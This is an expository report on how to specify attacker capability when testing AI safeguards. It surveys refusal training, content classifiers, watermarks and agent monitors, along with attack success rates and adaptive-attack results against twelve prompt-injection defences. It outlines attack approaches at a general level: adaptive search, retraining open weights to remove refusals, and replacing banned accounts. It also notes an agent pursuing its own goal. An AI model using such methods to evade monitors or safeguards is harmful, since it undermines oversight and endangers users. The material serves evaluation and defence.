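# Choosing the attacker's capability level when evaluating AI safeguards

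## Safeguards, red teams and attack success rates

An AI safeguard is a technical measure meant to stop, detect or trace harmful use or harmful behaviour of an AI system. Examples include a filter that keeps a chatbot from helping with a chemical weapon and a hidden mark that lets a company recognise text its own model wrote. Developers and outside evaluators test safeguards by attacking them and counting how often the attacks work. When almost no attacks work, they can't tell from the count alone whether the safeguard is strong or whether someone with more time, skill or equipment would have got through.

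*What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News* (Irarrázaval, 2026) describes a public challenge in which about 2,000 people emailed an AI assistant to try to make it leak a secret. They made 6,000 attempts, roughly three each, and every attempt failed. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) took this as a sign that the large AI companies' training against such attacks is working. He still advised against relying on that training wherever a successful attack could do irreversible damage, because 6,000 failures do not rule out success by a more sophisticated attacker. Irarrázaval also cautioned that a patient attacker who trades twenty emails with the assistant is more dangerous than one who sends twenty variations at once.

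The assistant ran on Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's most capable model, and Irarrázaval thought that was probably why nobody succeeded. But VentureBeat reported that Anthropic's own tests of Opus 4.6 gave very different results in different settings. In a constrained coding environment, an attack failed on all 200 attempts. When the model was operating a graphical interface, the same attack succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. So the model alone can't explain why the 6,000 emails failed.

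Such a result raises three questions. How did the evaluators specify the attacker? What does a red team (the people or models who attack a safeguard for the evaluators) miss when it is weaker than the model it is attacking? Should evaluators assume that real attackers have frontier-model assistance, meaning help from a model at or near the highest capability that exists at the time?

### Four kinds of safeguard

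The oldest safeguard on chatbots is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model to turn down certain requests. Some developers add jailbreak filters, which screen or reword a prompt before it reaches the model. An attacker defeats these safeguards by getting a useful answer to a request that the model should have refused. The answer has to be useful because a model can fail to refuse and still produce nonsense.

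Content classifiers are models, separate from the assistant, that read its inputs and outputs. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a design in which an input classifier rejects harmful requests before the assistant sees them. An output classifier then reads the request and the answer together and blocks harmful answers. The attacker has to get past both classifiers and the assistant's own refusals, and still get a useful answer.

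A watermark is a statistical pattern that the provider leaves in a model's text so that a detector can later identify where the text came from. It prevents nothing by itself. *Know the Design, Pick the Attack* (Carmona, Irureta and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to defeat a watermark. An attacker can erase it, so that machine text passes as human, or forge it, so that text the model never wrote appears to come from the model.

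Monitors review what an AI agent does. An agent is a model that carries out tasks with tools such as a command line or a web browser, so it can cause harm without a human acting on its answer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a monitor for a coding agent, in which a second model checks each potentially risky action before it runs and blocks the ones the user did not authorise. The monitor fails when a harmful action goes through. The adversary is less obvious here than with the other safeguards, because only one of the four reasons Anthropic lists for why an agent might do something dangerous involves a human attacker. In that case an outsider has hijacked the agent, while in the other three the agent is overeager, makes an honest mistake, or pursues a goal of its own.

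Terminology varies between organisations. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* deals with "misuse safeguards", which stop users from eliciting harmful information or actions from a model. The term includes refusal training and content classifiers but excludes watermarks, as well as monitors for threats that don't come from the user.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

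In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user. The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines a jailbreak as a direct attack, made through prompts, meant to get around restrictions on a model's outputs. In a prompt injection, the attacker is a third party who plants instructions in something the model will read on the user's behalf, such as a web page, an email or a shared document. The user is often the victim. The strangers writing to Irarrázaval's assistant were attempting prompt injection, because the secret belonged to the assistant's owner.

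Some documents use "prompt injection" for both. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, the document of test results published with the model, does this, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. It calls a user's attempt to override higher-priority instructions "direct" prompt injection and the third-party version "indirect". Whatever the names, the distinction is worth keeping because the failure rates can differ. In OpenAI's August 2026 update, the largest version of the model failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks and 3.77% of indirect ones.

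### Red team, target and threat model

Clymer and colleagues define a red team as people with a financial or other incentive to safely show a developer that they can evade its safeguards. Models now do some of this work too. An automated attacker called GPT-Red generated OpenAI's direct attacks. The target, meaning whatever the red team attacks, can be a bare model or a whole system with classifiers around it. A headline figure can easily omit which one was tested. After 200 attempts, the attack success rate against Opus 4.6 was 78.6% without additional safeguards and 57.1% with them.

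A threat model is the stated set of assumptions about an attacker's goal, knowledge, access and resources. Clymer and colleagues, for example, consider a novice with little or no experience in the relevant field and less than $30,000 to spend, and they require red-team members who are on average more competent than that novice. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the idea a more formal shape. For them a threat model for jailbreaking has three parts:

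- a criterion for which responses count as a success
- a distribution of harmful goals from which the test requests are a sample
- the conditions of the attack, including the attacker's information, resources and constraints

Evaluators often leave at least one of these assumptions unstated, so readers have to guess it from the experimental set-up. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guide for developers, recommends comparing the red team's expertise, resources and time with those of the relevant threat actor. If the red team falls short, the guide recommends that evaluators compensate, for instance by giving it extra access to the model or by splitting a hard task into easier pieces.

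Anyone can download and alter the parameters of an open-weight model. An attacker can therefore retrain the model until it no longer refuses harmful requests, so refusal training protects it much less than it protects a model that stays on its developer's servers. Attackers can also practise on open-weight models, and NIST notes that attacks found this way can work on closed systems too.

Attacks that carry over from one model to another are usually weaker, though, than attacks built for the target. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an outside evaluation by Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's newest models with the monitor switched on. But the evaluators had tuned the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, which was not among those tested. The same attacks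 still succeeded 5.83% of the time against GPT-5.6 under OpenAI's equivalent monitor. The result is good evidence about attackers who use ready-made attacks, but much weaker evidence about adaptive attackers, who change their attacks to suit the safeguard.

### What an attack success rate counts

Evaluators usually report their results as an attack success rate: the share of test cases in which at least one permitted attempt succeeds. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, write it as

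$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[\text{some attempt } t \le K \text{ on request } i \text{ passes the judge}\right]$$

where $n$ is the number of harmful requests, $K$ is the number of attempts allowed on each, and the judge is the person or program that decides whether a response counts as a success. The name is a little misleading. As Chouldechova and colleagues point out, the rate is a fraction of the attacker's goals and not of the attacks. An attacker who fails 24 times on a request and succeeds on the 25th scores the same as one who succeeds at once.

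The attack success rate can depend heavily on $K$, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose each attempt on a harmful request has an independent 4% chance of getting past a safeguard. With one attempt per request, the expected attack success rate is 4%. With 25 attempts per request against the same safeguard, the chance of at least one success on a given request is $1 - 0.96^{25}$, or about 64%.

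It would be convenient if one could convert the first figure into the second, but that works only if every request is equally hard. Here are three imaginary safeguards that all score 4% on a single attempt:

| How the safeguard fails | 1 attempt per request | 25 attempts per request |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 requests have a 4% chance per attempt | 4% | 64% |
| Ten requests have a 40% chance, the rest none | 4% | 10% |
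| Four requests always get through, the rest never | 4% | 4% |

Real models show the same effect. Chouldechova and colleagues varied the randomness of word selection in two versions of the open-weight model Llama 2. The one-attempt success rate stayed near 20% in all but the most random settings, while the rate of at least one success in 49 attempts rose with randomness. Many requests that had almost no chance of success at low randomness had a small chance at higher randomness, which is enough for an attacker who can keep trying.

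Differences in the number of attempts undermine many published comparisons of attack success rates. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined one in which Huang and colleagues reported 89% for their own attack and 31% for a rival. The 89% came from choosing the best of 392 responses per request, and the 31% came from a single response. If each response has a 1% chance of success, 392 responses give a 98% chance of at least one success. Chouldechova and colleagues also put plain harmful requests to a Llama 2 model 50 times each, without using any attack, and got a success rate of 83%. In an earlier study, the best of 17 elaborate jailbreaks scored 88% on that model, though with a different judge.

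The judge can change the measured attack success rate as much as the attacker does. Nguyen and colleagues scored eight attacks on three models by several methods. For one attack, a judge that only looked for the absence of refusal phrases gave a success rate of 96.0%, and a stricter judge, which asked whether the answer was specific and convincing, gave 2.7%. On one of the models, 31 of the 50 responses they reviewed just restated the request. Even a fairly accurate judge can give misleading results if it makes different kinds of mistakes on different models. In a worked example from Chouldechova and colleagues, the true success rate is 50% on each of two systems and the judge is right 80% of the time on both, but the measured rates are 60% and 46%.

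*Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an extreme case in which a developer could build the evaluator's judge into the defence and block whatever the judge flags as harmful. The defence would then score as perfectly safe, even if it let through harmful material that the judge failed to recognise.

The probability that someone will breach a deployed system depends on the attack success rate and also on how many people attack the system, how hard they try and what they want. An evaluation fixes the last three by assumption, so an attack success rate is not the probability of a breach.

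### False positives

A safeguard that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero but, as Rando and colleagues note, is useless. A success rate therefore means little without the false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless cases that the safeguard wrongly blocks or flags. A content classifier produces a false positive when it blocks an ordinary question. A watermark detector produces one when it flags a passage that the model did not write, which can mean accusing a student of cheating.

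Two more invented safeguards each receive 100 harmful requests and 1,000 ordinary ones. The first lets through 4 harmful requests and refuses 5 ordinary ones. The second lets through 1 harmful request but refuses 300 ordinary ones. The second looks four times as good on attack success rate alone, but hardly anyone would deploy it because it refuses so many ordinary requests.

False-positive rates depend on the test set too. The classifiers in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's system for blocking jailbreaks, wrongly flagged 1.5% of chemistry questions from a fairly easy exam set and 26% from a much harder one, so a chemist and a casual user would judge that safeguard quite differently. Watermark detectors need very low false-positive rates, which take a lot of text to verify, so *TextSeal* (2026) tested its detector on a million unwatermarked Wikipedia passages. *Constitutional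 Classifiers++* (2026) compares four classifier systems on how often red-teamers found serious vulnerabilities, how much computation each system needed and how much real traffic it refused.

Anthropic's monitor for its coding agent illustrates the trade-off between wrongful blocks and missed dangerous actions. A fast first check wrongly blocked 8.5% of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees' agents and missed 6.6% of a set of real dangerous actions. Adding a slower second check, which re-examines whatever the first one flags, cut wrongful blocks to 0.4%, from about 850 actions to about 40. Misses rose to 17%, but that figure represents about nine of only 52 dangerous actions and could easily be off by several points. Anthropic accepted the extra misses because people who face constant interruptions stop reading the warnings or turn the protection off.

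In August 2026 Anthropic reported that a later version of the monitor missed 7% of deliberately malicious attacks from the safety company Apollo Research, down from 12%. The announcement gave no false-positive rate with those figures. Without one, it is hard to know how much of the improvement came from better telling harmful actions from harmless ones, and how much from simply blocking more actions.

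## What makes up an attacker's capability

Companies' safety policies often describe an attacker in two or three words. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, refers to "a determined actor", and Microsoft to "a low-skilled actor". Zhang (2026) collects these phrases in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* and objects that they are too vague to build a test on. A red team can't even tell from them whether it should have five attempts or a hundred.

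A usable description has to cover at least six things, because an attacker can have plenty of one and almost none of another:

- knowledge of the defence: what the attacker knows about how the safeguard works before the attack starts
- access: which parts of the target the attacker can observe or change
- skill: what the attacker can do unaided
- AI assistance: what models other than the target contribute to the attack
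- attack budget: the attempts, queries, computation, money and time the attacker may spend
- tolerance of being flagged or banned: how many detected attempts the attacker can absorb before giving up or losing access

The components of an attacker's capability are easy to confuse. Giving an attacker the safeguard's design document adds to their knowledge but not their access, since they still see only the system's replies. Letting them use a second chatbot adds assistance but not skill, because they lose the benefit if the chatbot is taken away. Doubling the permitted attempts adds to the budget, but an attacker whose account closes after the fifth suspicious message will never use the extra attempts.

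### Knowledge of the defence

Cryptographers conventionally assume that an attacker knows a system's design and lacks only the secret key. This is called Kerckhoffs's principle, after the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy learned everything about it except the key. Designs leak because many people build and use them and enemies capture equipment, and replacing a compromised design is slow. A key is short, few people hold it, and they can change it quickly.

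The principle fits some AI safeguards better than others. Some watermarks have a secret key, so it's clear what to withhold. A content classifier has secret parameters, but they are a poor substitute for a key because replacing them means retraining the classifier, and an attack on the old version may still work on the new one. Refusal training has nothing like a key. A reasonable way to apply the principle to a classifier is to tell the red team what the classifier reads, which topics it blocks and how the developer trained it, and to withhold only the parameters and the exact blocking threshold.

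Most real attackers know much less than that, so a test that assumes this much knowledge will probably make the safeguard look weaker than it is on the day of release. But developers publish papers about their defences, and attackers tell each other what works. If a safeguard did well only because the red team knew little about it, that result can stop being true without anyone noticing. It seems better to test against an informed attacker and treat any remaining secrecy as extra protection.

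The U.S. AI Safety Institute asks for less in its draft guide. It recommends giving the red team at least as much information as a real attacker would have, and stating explicitly where the team lacks full information about the safeguards' design. Without that disclosure, a reader can't tell whether a safeguard withstood informed attackers or ones who were guessing. The Institute also wants developers to consider what information about ways around the safeguard may later become public.

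The Common Criteria is an international standard for certifying the security of products such as smartcards. Under its evaluation manual, *CEM:2022* (2022), evaluators at the most demanding grade work from the product's design documents and implementation. They then score each weakness they find partly by how much an outsider would need to know to exploit it. A product therefore gets some credit for keeping its design secret, which a strict follower of Kerckhoffs would not allow.

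### Access

Access is usually described in levels. The lowest is black-box access, where the attacker sees only what any user sees. For example, if a classifier gives each request $x$ a score $s(x)$ and blocks it when the score is above a threshold $\tau$, the attacker learns only whether $s(x) > \tau$ from each attempt.

An attacker with the next level of access also sees output scores, which might be the classifier's own score or the probabilities the model assigned to possible next words. If the classifier blocks requests that score above 0.5, it blocks both a request that scores 0.97 and one that scores 0.62. An attacker who sees only outputs learns that both were blocked, while an attacker who sees the scores also learns that the second came closer to getting through.

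An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights and internal states. They can calculate how a small change to the input would move the score, whereas other attackers have to try changes one by one. They can also do this on their own computers, where nobody counts their queries or closes their accounts.

White-box access used to mean reading a model without changing it. Rando and colleagues explain that this restriction made sense for image classifiers, because an attacker who could retrain one could train it to be wrong. Someone who wants harmful information from a language model doesn't care whether the model stays good at everything else, so retraining it is a real attack. An evaluation that allows white-box access should therefore state whether the attacker may alter the weights or only read them.

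The rungs aren't strictly ordered, either. Some developers let customers fine-tune a model (train it further on their own data) through an online service, so a customer can change a model without having access to its weights. The U.S. AI Safety Institute warns that such fine-tuning can make a model refuse dangerous requests less often.

A single label also doesn't describe a whole system, because attackers can have different access to different parts of it. If a company puts a private classifier around an open-weight assistant, every attacker has white-box access to the assistant and black-box access to the classifier. Calling this whole system either "black-box" or "white-box" would be badly misleading.

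The U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends considering every level of access a threat actor might have and finding the lowest one at which the red team succeeds. The result then includes the level of access the red team needed. Reporting that the team failed with output-only access but succeeded once it saw the scores is more useful than reporting either finding alone, because the developer then knows not to expose the scores.

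### Skill and AI assistance

Zhang separates technical sophistication from prior domain knowledge, two kinds of skill that evaluators often merge. Technical sophistication is the ability to use and modify AI models, and Zhang divides it into five tiers. The lowest tier is people who type prompts into an existing interface. Above them are people who run their own copy of a model or build workflows around it, followed by people who change its weights. The top tier is people who extend what the field thought possible. Prior domain knowledge is expertise in the field where the harm would occur, such as virology or computer intrusion.

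Jailbreaking skill and domain knowledge both matter for attacks on safeguards. An experienced jailbreaker who doesn't know chemistry may get an answer out of a model and be unable to tell that it's wrong, so a red team made up entirely of jailbreakers can overstate its successes unless someone with domain knowledge checks them. A chemist might spot the error at once but never get past the classifier, and a team of chemists can miss attacks that would be obvious to a jailbreaker.

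AI assistance should have its own entry because it can change while the attacker's own skills stay the same. The same novice can do more a year later if a better model has come out. The specification should name the assisting model, or at least a date and a class of model, because "with AI assistance" is too vague to be much use. It should also state whether the model still refuses harmful requests, since many models will decline to help attack another model.

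### Attack budget and tolerance of being flagged

The attack budget covers several kinds of resources, but evaluators tend to report only one. A limit of 25 attempts per request restricts an attacker very little if they can first practise for a month on open-weight models. Evaluators should therefore state whether the budget counts only queries to the target or also practice elsewhere.

Budget and skill also overlap, because an attacker can hire skilled people. Zhang deals with a similar overlap by counting what an attacker controls now as infrastructure and what they could still buy as financial capacity. An evaluator can apply the same rule here by listing only the skills the attackers have on the first day and counting any they might acquire later as part of the budget.

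Tolerance of being flagged is the component that evaluations most easily leave out, since a red team working for the developer usually has nothing to fear from a ban. It can greatly affect an attacker's chance of success. In the earlier hypothetical, each attempt has a 4% chance of getting past the safeguard, so 25 attempts give a 64% chance of at least one success. Suppose the provider flags every failed attempt and closes an account after five flags. An attacker with one account gets five attempts, and the chance of success falls to $1 - 0.96^{5}$, or about 18%. An attacker who can replace the account four times gets all 25 attempts, which brings the chance back to 64%.

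Both attackers have the same skill and access, and both are willing to make 25 attempts. They differ in how cheaply they can get new accounts and how much they mind being noticed. Someone who fears arrest may stop at the first warning, while a bored teenager may be encouraged by it to keep trying.

### Why "strong" and "weak" don't form a scale

A novice with white-box access has the highest level of access but nearly the lowest level of skill. On their own, they may not be able to do anything with the weights. In Zhang's tiers, a person who can only prompt through an existing interface is two levels below someone who builds workflows around a model and three below someone who can modify it. But the novice can download a version that someone else has already altered, and then needs little skill to get past the refusals, though they still need it to judge the answers. An evaluator who lists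 this attacker's access and skill also has to state whether the attacker may use other people's work.

Whether an expert with ten queries is a stronger attacker than a novice with 1,000 depends on the safeguard. If the safeguard lets through a random 2% of attempts, whoever makes them, the expert has about an 18% chance of at least one success and the novice is almost certain to succeed. If the safeguard has a single flaw that only long experience would reveal, the expert might well find it, and the novice would probably use up all 1,000 queries without finding it.

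A state that has stolen an assistant's weights may never encounter the provider's safeguards, however capable it is. It can run the assistant without the provider's classifiers and train away the refusals, so the results of testing those classifiers don't apply to it. The U.S. AI Safety Institute distinguishes break-ins from the misuse of legitimately obtained access, and counts jailbreaks as misuse. If the same state wanted to use the public service, it might act cautiously, because exposure could harm it more than it would harm an individual.

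These cases fit a simple formal picture. Write attacker A's levels on the six components as $a_1, \dots, a_6$ and attacker B's as $b_1, \dots, b_6$. A is at least as capable as B when

$$a_i \ge b_i \quad \text{for every component } i.$$

If attacker A has at least as much of every component as attacker B, a safeguard that withstands the best A can do should also withstand B, because A could ignore the extra resources and do what B does. If A is ahead on some components and behind on others, withstanding A implies nothing about B. Capability therefore gives only a partial order of attackers, and in many pairs neither is stronger.

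Zhang's first worked example is a lone researcher with graduate training in microbiology, a university laboratory, several months and less than $1,000. The second is a group of five criminals with better technical skills, rented infrastructure and between $50,000 and $1 million, but less than a week and little knowledge of their target. The researcher has more domain knowledge and time but is behind on everything else. Zhang notes that "moderately capable" would fit both, although they call for quite different tests.

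### How existing schemes grade attackers

The AI Security Institute's February 2025 principles for evaluating misuse safeguards set out five steps but do not grade attackers by capability. The developer states what the safeguards must achieve, lists them, documents the evidence that they work, plans regular reassessment, and decides whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient. In the first step, the Institute calls it "valuable" to also state the threat actors and any assumptions.

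Developers should name the attacker at that point, before seeing any results, so that they can't later choose one whom the safeguard happened to stop. But this step is described only as "valuable", not required, and two developers could complete all five steps against very different attackers. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* introduced an example safety case that specifies the attacker more closely, as a novice with $30,000.

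The Institute's list of safeguards distinguishes those that stop a person who is already using the system from those that keep the person out altogether. This helps with specifying attackers, because a developer who relies on keeping people out needs to estimate how easily they can come back, which is the tolerance component of capability.

Zhang's taxonomy is much more detailed. It grades an attacker's organisation, infrastructure, money and time as well as the two kinds of skill. Five of the six attributes have five tiers and infrastructure has four, which allows $5^5 \times 4 = 12{,}500$ profiles. Zhang wants developers to fill in a profile before they design the evaluation, as medical researchers register a trial before they know its outcome.

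The tiers draw on evidence, but not evidence about jailbreaking. The money tiers range from under $1,000 to over $10 million, partly because nearly all of 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 cost less than about $50,000. The time tiers range from under a day to over six months, based on how long past terrorists planned and how long computer intruders went undetected. These figures are a fair guide to who might want a weapon, but they are little help in estimating how long such a person would persist with a chatbot that kept refusing.

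The taxonomy also has no attribute for knowledge of the defence, access to the target or tolerance of being banned. That makes sense for the open-weight models Zhang mainly had in mind, since everyone has the weights and no one can ban a user. The taxonomy would need all three attributes to cover a model that runs on its developer's servers.

An older scheme from the research organisation RAND, which Zhang summarises, ranks attackers on a single scale of five levels, from amateurs to the top-priority operations of the most capable state-level institutions. The second level is one person proficient in information security, with a few weeks, up to $10,000 and personal equipment. RAND designed the scheme for theft of model weights, where a single scale is defensible because organisations with a lot of money usually also have people and time. Attackers of a public chatbot more often have plenty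 of one resource and little of another. For example, a patient amateur can keep trying for months while spending almost nothing.

Evaluators using the Common Criteria rate attacks rather than attackers. For each weakness, they score the time, expertise, knowledge of the product, opportunity and equipment an attack would need, then add the five scores to get its "attack potential". *Scheme Note 22 Vulnerability Assessment*, from the Swedish defence procurement agency FMV, lists the resulting levels as Basic, Enhanced-Basic, Moderate, High and Beyond High.

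The verdict therefore depends on a specified level of attacker. At one of the higher grades, a product passes if it is "resistant to an attacker possessing a Moderate attack potential", and it fails if anyone with less than High potential could exploit a weakness. Evaluators who find a harder attack report it as a residual vulnerability, with its values on all five factors. FMV requires them to report only those one level up, on the grounds that they typically won't recognise much harder ones. This implies that evaluators can't certify resistance to attacks they can't imagine.

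Adding the points together, however, brings back the problem of the single scale. According to slides from the industry body GlobalPlatform (2026), time contributes from 1 to 19 points, expertise from 0 to 8, knowledge from 0 to 11 and opportunity from 0 to 10. An attack that takes a layman more than six months, using only public information, gets 19 points for time and none for expertise or knowledge. An attack that takes several experts less than a week, using the most closely guarded design information, gets $1 + 8 + 11 = 20$. If both attacks need the same opportunity and equipment, their totals differ by one point. A developer would defend against them in very different ways, so the separate values are more useful than the total.

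The smartcard version of the scheme scores finding an attack separately from carrying it out. Knowledge of the product can add at most 9 points to the score for finding an attack and at most 5 to the score for carrying it out. AI evaluations could use the same split, because an expert may need weeks to find a universal jailbreak that any novice can then copy. A universal jailbreak is a single strategy that works on most harmful requests in a domain. GlobalPlatform describes the scaling of attacks as "catastrophic" in its slides.

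Neither detailed scheme covers all six components:

| Component | Zhang | Common Criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the defence | No attribute | Knowledge of the product |
| Access | No attribute | Opportunity, in part |
| Skill | Technical sophistication, prior domain knowledge | Expertise |
| AI assistance | No separate attribute | No separate factor |
| Attack budget | Money, time, infrastructure, organisation | Time, equipment |
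| Tolerance of being flagged | No attribute | Opportunity, if at all |

The most awkward gap is AI assistance. The Common Criteria manual acknowledges that attack tools and information on the internet can substantially raise an attacker's potential. A capable model would presumably affect the score in the same indirect way, by reducing the time or expertise an attack needs. The score for an unchanged product would then go out of date each time a better model appeared.

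### Which attacker the official documents name

The most precisely described attacker in the official texts is a thief, defined in the safety and security chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), where GPAI stands for general-purpose AI. According to the European Commission, the chapter concerns only the few companies providing the most advanced models. Companies that sign it must specify which attackers their security measures are meant to keep out, including "non-state external threats". The Code defines these as the equivalent of about ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation, and who already have major attack infrastructure but no access to the company.

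This definition applies to stealing a model or accessing it without authorisation. For safeguards against misuse, the Code requires only that they be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as jailbreaking and fine-tuning attacks, and that companies test whether they work under such pressure. Neither requirement specifies an attacker.

Under a separate rule, evaluators must be at least as capable at elicitation (drawing out a model's full ability during a test) as the misuse actors relevant to the risk scenario. But the company writes the scenario, so it also chooses those actors.

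The Code is more specific about the evaluators, though it doesn't say which attackers they represent. It suggests qualifications such as a PhD or three years' relevant work, and at least 20 business days for most evaluations. It also provides for access, where appropriate, to the model's internal states and to a version with the fewest safeguards. Twenty business days is about a month, while the hypothetical thieves the Code describes have several months.

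The U.S. AI Safety Institute's January 2025 draft leaves the choice of threat actor to the developer. Its appendix on chemical and biological misuse gives three example profiles of non-state actors: an organised violent group with some funding, an individual with advanced scientific training, and a lone actor or small group with little expertise or money. It treats states as a separate category with many scientists and specialised facilities. The appendix also lists what to assess for each profile, including the ability to fine-tune models and bypass safeguards, but doesn't quantify these capabilities.

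The draft acknowledges that organisations may be unable to reproduce a malicious actor's time, resources or expertise accurately. It asks them to document the red team's composition, expertise, resources, access and time. If developers did that consistently, readers could at least work out which attackers a test had covered.

For the AI companies, Zhang extracted every description of a threat actor from twelve published safety frameworks, as they stood on 21 April 2026. The three best-known developers used these phrases:

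| Framework | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.1 | People with "basic technical backgrounds"; for novel weapons, "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" | None named |
| OpenAI, version 2 | "'novice' actors", "an expert", "terrorists" | "unilateral actors", "professional hackers" |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | "low to medium resourced actors" | "well-resourced state actors" |

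Most of these phrases describe people a model might help to do harm, which isn't quite the same as describing who will attack the safeguard. A biology novice who would benefit from a model's help may be very good at jailbreaking, or may know someone who is. Google DeepMind makes a similar distinction in its framework, judging that the people a model would help most with such weapons are unlikely to be able to steal the model.

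OpenAI comes closest to giving evaluators a rule. In its framework, OpenAI aims to approximate "the high end of expected elicitation by threat actors" and to fit the test to the access those actors would probably have. That standard is sensible, but it doesn't specify the number of attempts, amount of money or level of AI assistance, so an outsider can't check whether a particular test met it.

The most complete description in Zhang's collection comes from Magic, a much smaller company. Its 2024 policy describes a malicious actor as able as a talented computer science undergraduate, with three months and $1 million of computing. That covers skill, time and money, but not knowledge, access or what happens when someone notices the attack. Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia described no actor for either kind of harm.

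Nothing prevents a developer from being more exact than this. With the attacker's goal added to the six components, a specification for testing a content classifier fits into one long sentence, here with invented numbers:

> The attackers are two people with chemistry degrees and a year's experience of jailbreaking chatbots, who want a complete and correct answer to at least one of 50 prohibited chemistry questions. They have read everything the developer has published about its classifiers but do not know the classifiers' parameters or thresholds, and they see only the text that the deployed system returns. They can use the most capable open-weight model available on the day the test begins, with its refusals removed. They may send 2,000 queries to the target and practise on other models as much as 30 days and $10,000 allow. They give up once the provider has banned their fifth account.

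## Attackers who adapt to the defence, and how much they may spend

Two red teams with the same knowledge, skill and number of attempts can get very different results, depending on what they do after an attempt fails. In a static test, the attackers try the next attack in a fixed set that someone wrote before seeing the safeguard. An adaptive attacker looks at what went wrong and changes the attack.

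By 2025, most published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections had faced only static tests or automated attacks with small budgets. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) re-tested twelve of these defences with adaptive attacks, which succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The majority of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

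### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

The twelve defences work in four ways. Prompting defences add text to what the model reads, such as by repeating the user's request after any untrusted material. Training defences fine-tune the model on examples of attacks. Filtering defences put a separate detector before or after the model. Secret-knowledge defences hide something from the attacker, such as a word the model must repeat, and check whether the untrusted material interferes with this.

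| Type | Defence | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | 95% or more |
| Prompting | RPO | 98% |
| Training | Circuit Breakers, StruQ | 100% |
| Training | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Filtering | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | 90% or more |
| Filtering | PIGuard | 71% |
| Secret knowledge | Data Sentinel | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
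| Secret knowledge | MELON | 95% |

Nasr and colleagues used four families of attacker, all of which repeatedly propose attacks, score them and use the best to propose better ones. Gradient attackers have white-box access and calculate which changes to the text would help. Reinforcement-learning attackers train a model on the results of its own attempts. Search attackers have a model rewrite the most promising earlier attempts, and human attackers do the same by hand. No defence faced all four families. The researchers used the gradient attack only against RPO, because such methods are still unreliable on text. They used reinforcement learning against four defences, and search and human attackers against the other eight.

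The clearest contrast between static and adaptive testing comes from AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and travel tasks for AI agents. Its static attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, while adaptive search succeeded at least 95% of the time. Against MetaSecAlign, a model trained by its developers to resist injections, the success rate rose from 2% with static attacks to 96% with adaptive search. The low static figures come from favourable pairings of defence and model, though. The 1% was measured with Spotlighting added to MetaSecAlign, where adaptive search reached 99%. When Spotlighting protected Gemini 2.5 Pro, the static attack already worked 28% of the time.

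GPT-5 Mini is perhaps a better example of what a static test can miss. The static attack never succeeded against it, with any of the defences or with none, while the search attack succeeded between 47% and 81% of the time, depending on the defence. Anyone who ran only the static test would have concluded that the defences were all equally good and that the model didn't need them.

PIGuard, the most resistant detector, held the search attack to a 71% success rate on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 49% on GPT-5 Mini. But with PIGuard, an agent built on Gemini 2.5 Pro completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks, down from 74% without a defence. Nasr and colleagues doubt that the detectors would stay even modestly robust if tuned to an acceptable false-positive rate. They also gave the search attacker each detector's confidence score, which most real attackers would not see, so some of its success against filters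 may depend on that access.

Results against the MELON defence give a rough measure of how much knowing a defence helps an attacker. The search attack succeeded 76% of the time against one model with MELON when the attacker had no information about the defence, and 95% of the time when the attacker knew the published paper and the implementation. Secrecy lowered the success rate, but not nearly enough to rely on it as protection.

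The human attackers were more than 500 people in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes. They beat every challenge. In 29 scenarios, humans and the search attack faced the same defence and model. At least one person succeeded on each scenario, while the search succeeded on 69% of them with up to 800 queries per scenario. This comparison somewhat overstates the humans' advantage, because it pools everyone who tried a scenario but gives the search attack a single run. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. The result also predates newer automated attackers such as OpenAI's GPT-Red.

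Most human submissions failed. On one MELON challenge, 11.1% of submissions succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro without the defence and 0.4% with it, a more than 25-fold reduction. Attackers still beat the defence, because only one of the hundreds of entrants had to succeed.

Nasr and colleagues left out some defences because those defences would have done better. If an agent fixes its whole plan before reading any untrusted material, that material can't make it take a new action, so in most of their scenarios the attack was bound to fail. Such designs suit only some tasks. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an adaptive attacker that evolved its strategy over hundreds of rounds broke every defence that relied on the model to protect itself. A filter in ordinary application code, which checked each response for secrets before the user saw it, leaked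 nothing in 15,000 attacks. But a dangerous chemistry answer is harder for a program to recognise than a known secret.

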